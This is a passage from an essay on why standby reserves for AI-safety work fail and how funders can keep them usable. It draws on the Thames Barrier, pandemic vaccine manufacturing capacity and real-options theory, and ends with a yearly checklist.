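Short notice limits which preparations can wait for a trigger. If an alarm is likely to give three months' notice, there is time to release money, move staff or switch computers to safety work, but not to complete a two-year security project or pass a new law. Those need a calendar deadline, such as 2040 for the Environment Agency, which has to make its decision by then whether or not experts agree.

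### Why reserves fail when people call on them

Equipment and knowledge decay when unused. The cost of the Thames plan has risen by about half since 2012, partly because flood defences deteriorated faster than the agency expected. AI safety tools are likely to decay faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

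Skills disappear as people leave. If a fifth of a trained team leaves each year and nobody trains the replacements, only about half of the original skill is left after three years, even though the organisation chart looks the same.

Giving a reserve regular work protects well against both problems, but the work can divert it from its purpose. The Thames Barrier exists to stop storm tides, but operators also close it to reduce floods from the river itself, and communities in west London have come to depend on this. According to the Environment Agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary*, the barrier will stop managing smaller river floods from 2035, once those communities have other arrangements. Withdrawing this secondary use will have taken twelve years from the revised plan. A foundation that rents out its computers until the window opens could face the same difficulty, with much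 less time to withdraw the use and customers who have contracts.

People may also be reluctant to use a reserve, because the official who releases it takes the blame for a false alarm, while the blame for waiting is usually shared. The same agency closes the barrier as a precaution when it isn't sure how high the tide will be, and hopes to reduce such closures with better forecasts. It can be cautious because it can reopen the gates in a few hours. A foundation can't get back a billion dollars once it has spent it, so its staff will want much stronger evidence before releasing the money, unless the trustees have agreed on a smaller first step.

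These problems compound. Suppose a reserve is usable only if it is in working order, has enough skilled staff, has not been diverted, and is released in time. If each condition has an independent 80% chance of being met, the reserve will be usable only 41% of the time. Raising each chance to 95% would roughly double that, to 81%. A funder could gain more from these improvements than from doubling the size of the reserve, since the additional money would be subject to the same failures.

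### Vaccine factories built ahead of need

Vaccine manufacturing is some of the best evidence on the value of standby capacity and how it can fail. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments had to decide how many production lines to pay for before they knew which vaccines would work. Castillo and colleagues (2021) estimated the value of those lines in the *Science* article *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply*.

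"Market Design to Accelerate COVID-19 Vaccine Supply" estimates that capacity for three billion vaccine courses a year was worth $17.4 trillion worldwide, or about $5,800 per course. Capacity for another billion courses a year would have completed widespread vaccination more than four months sooner and added a benefit of $576 to $989 per course. Governments were paying $6 to $40 per course at the time. A manufacturer that receives $40 for something worth several hundred dollars to society has too little reason to build spare capacity, so governments had a strong case for funding it directly.

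The extra billion courses were worth far less per course than the first three billion, but still many times their price. The comparison with AI safety is loose, because Castillo and colleagues were valuing factories for a known type of product and could estimate the deaths and lost income that a month's delay would cause. A funder has no such estimates for a month of safety research.

The estimates also assume that the capacity works. In 2012 the US government agreed to pay Emergent BioSolutions, a drug manufacturer, about $163 million towards a plant in Baltimore that would be ready to make vaccines in a pandemic. In 2020 the government placed a $628 million order, mostly to reserve production there. The plant was soon making the main ingredient of both the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines.

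In early 2021 a batch of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine was found to contain material from the AstraZeneca vaccine, and up to 15 million doses were lost. Federal inspectors who visited that April found poorly trained staff, unsanitary conditions and an inadequate investigation of the contamination. The government ended Emergent's contract in November 2021. Two US House committees reported in May 2022 that quality failures at the company had led to the loss of nearly 400 million doses in total. They blamed inexperienced staff, high turnover and weak quality control, and found that shortly before an inspection, employees had removed labels marking batches with possible quality problems.

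A June 2020 review for the government's vaccine programme had already raised concerns about whether the plant had enough trained staff, but by then there were few alternatives and little time to fix the problem. The premium had paid for a building and a place in the queue, but not for a workforce that had practised large-scale production.

Standby capacity worth ten times its price is still worth buying if it has a 50% chance of failing, so one plant's failure doesn't show that it is a bad investment. But the buyer should divide the order between several suppliers and pay at least partly for demonstrated output. For an AI safety reserve, that would mean paying a standby team every few months to complete a real evaluation, at full speed, on a model it has not seen before.

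### Options that nobody gives up

A reserve can also last too long. Adner and Levinthal's main criticism of real-options reasoning in business was that organisations are bad at abandoning options. An exploratory project usually has no expiry date, and its staff can change its goal. If a new material fails in aircraft, they can propose trying it in cars. Nobody can prove that every possible use will fail, and the next small experiment always looks cheap compared with what it might reveal. The firm therefore keeps paying for the project, even though the project was valued on the assumption that the firm would stop.

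Managers could prevent this by fixing the goal, the budget and the conditions for stopping in advance. Adner and Levinthal pointed out that a strict rule would also end projects that were about to discover something valuable but unplanned. It is harder to tell when a project has failed if it has more freedom to change direction.

Rita McGrath, Walter Ferrier and Aubrey Mendelow replied in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity* (2004) that Adner and Levinthal had drawn the theory's boundaries too narrowly, and that options reasoning is useful for a wider range of strategic choices. Another reply is that organisations also cling to failing projects they never thought of as options. On this view, the fault lies in how organisations make decisions, and explicitly treating a project as an option at least gives them a reason to write down when they will stop. Adner and Levinthal's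 criticism still applies to any organisation that uses the language of options without writing down its conditions for stopping.

A reserve for the window is especially vulnerable to going unspent, because its managers can always say that the window hasn't opened yet, and nobody can prove them wrong. Holding a large fund is also more comfortable than spending it. The remedy is to ask regularly whether the foundation would buy the same option today at this year's premium.

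Suppose a standby team costs $1 million a year beyond the value of its ordinary work, and would be worth $10 million if the window opened and the team performed as planned. If the team has a 40% chance of performing as planned, keeping it for another year is worthwhile only when the chance of the window opening that year is above 25%. If drills raise the team's reliability to 80%, the required chance falls to 12.5%. The yearly chance was 18% in Lifland's August forecast, so on that forecast the foundation should keep the team only if drills have shown it to be reliable enough. On Ord's forecast, the foundation should disband the team at either level of reliability, and on the November forecast it should keep the team at either level. These thresholds would be lower if the team would be expensive to rebuild.

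When an option reaches its expiry date, the foundation's trustees have to vote to renew it, or the money goes to the best project available at the time. This is less rigid than Adner and Levinthal's rule, since the trustees can renew a project that turns out to have an unexpected use. But they have to defend that decision instead of letting the payments continue by default.

### A checklist for keeping reserves usable

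A funder, laboratory or government can go through the following list for each reserve at least once a year, and more often when forecasts are changing quickly.

- Upkeep: give one person responsibility for the reserve and a budget to maintain it. Refit evaluation tools to each major new model, and replace staff before the people who trained them leave.
- Drills: release a small part of the reserve without notice, and count the days until it produces useful work. Use the result to update the estimated lead time and conversion loss.
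- Ordinary use: write into every rental or staffing agreement how quickly the reserve must come back, and recall it once to check.
- Triggers: write down the observation, who will supply the data, the action it sets off and how to stand down after a false alarm. Check that the supplier has agreed to keep providing the data.
- Named decision-makers: choose one person and a deputy who can take the first step alone, up to a fixed amount. For larger steps, set a deadline for the trustees' vote and say what happens if they miss it. A public body should check that its officials already have the legal power to act.
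- Expiry dates: set a date on which the option ends unless the trustees renew it, and name the project that will receive the money if they don't.
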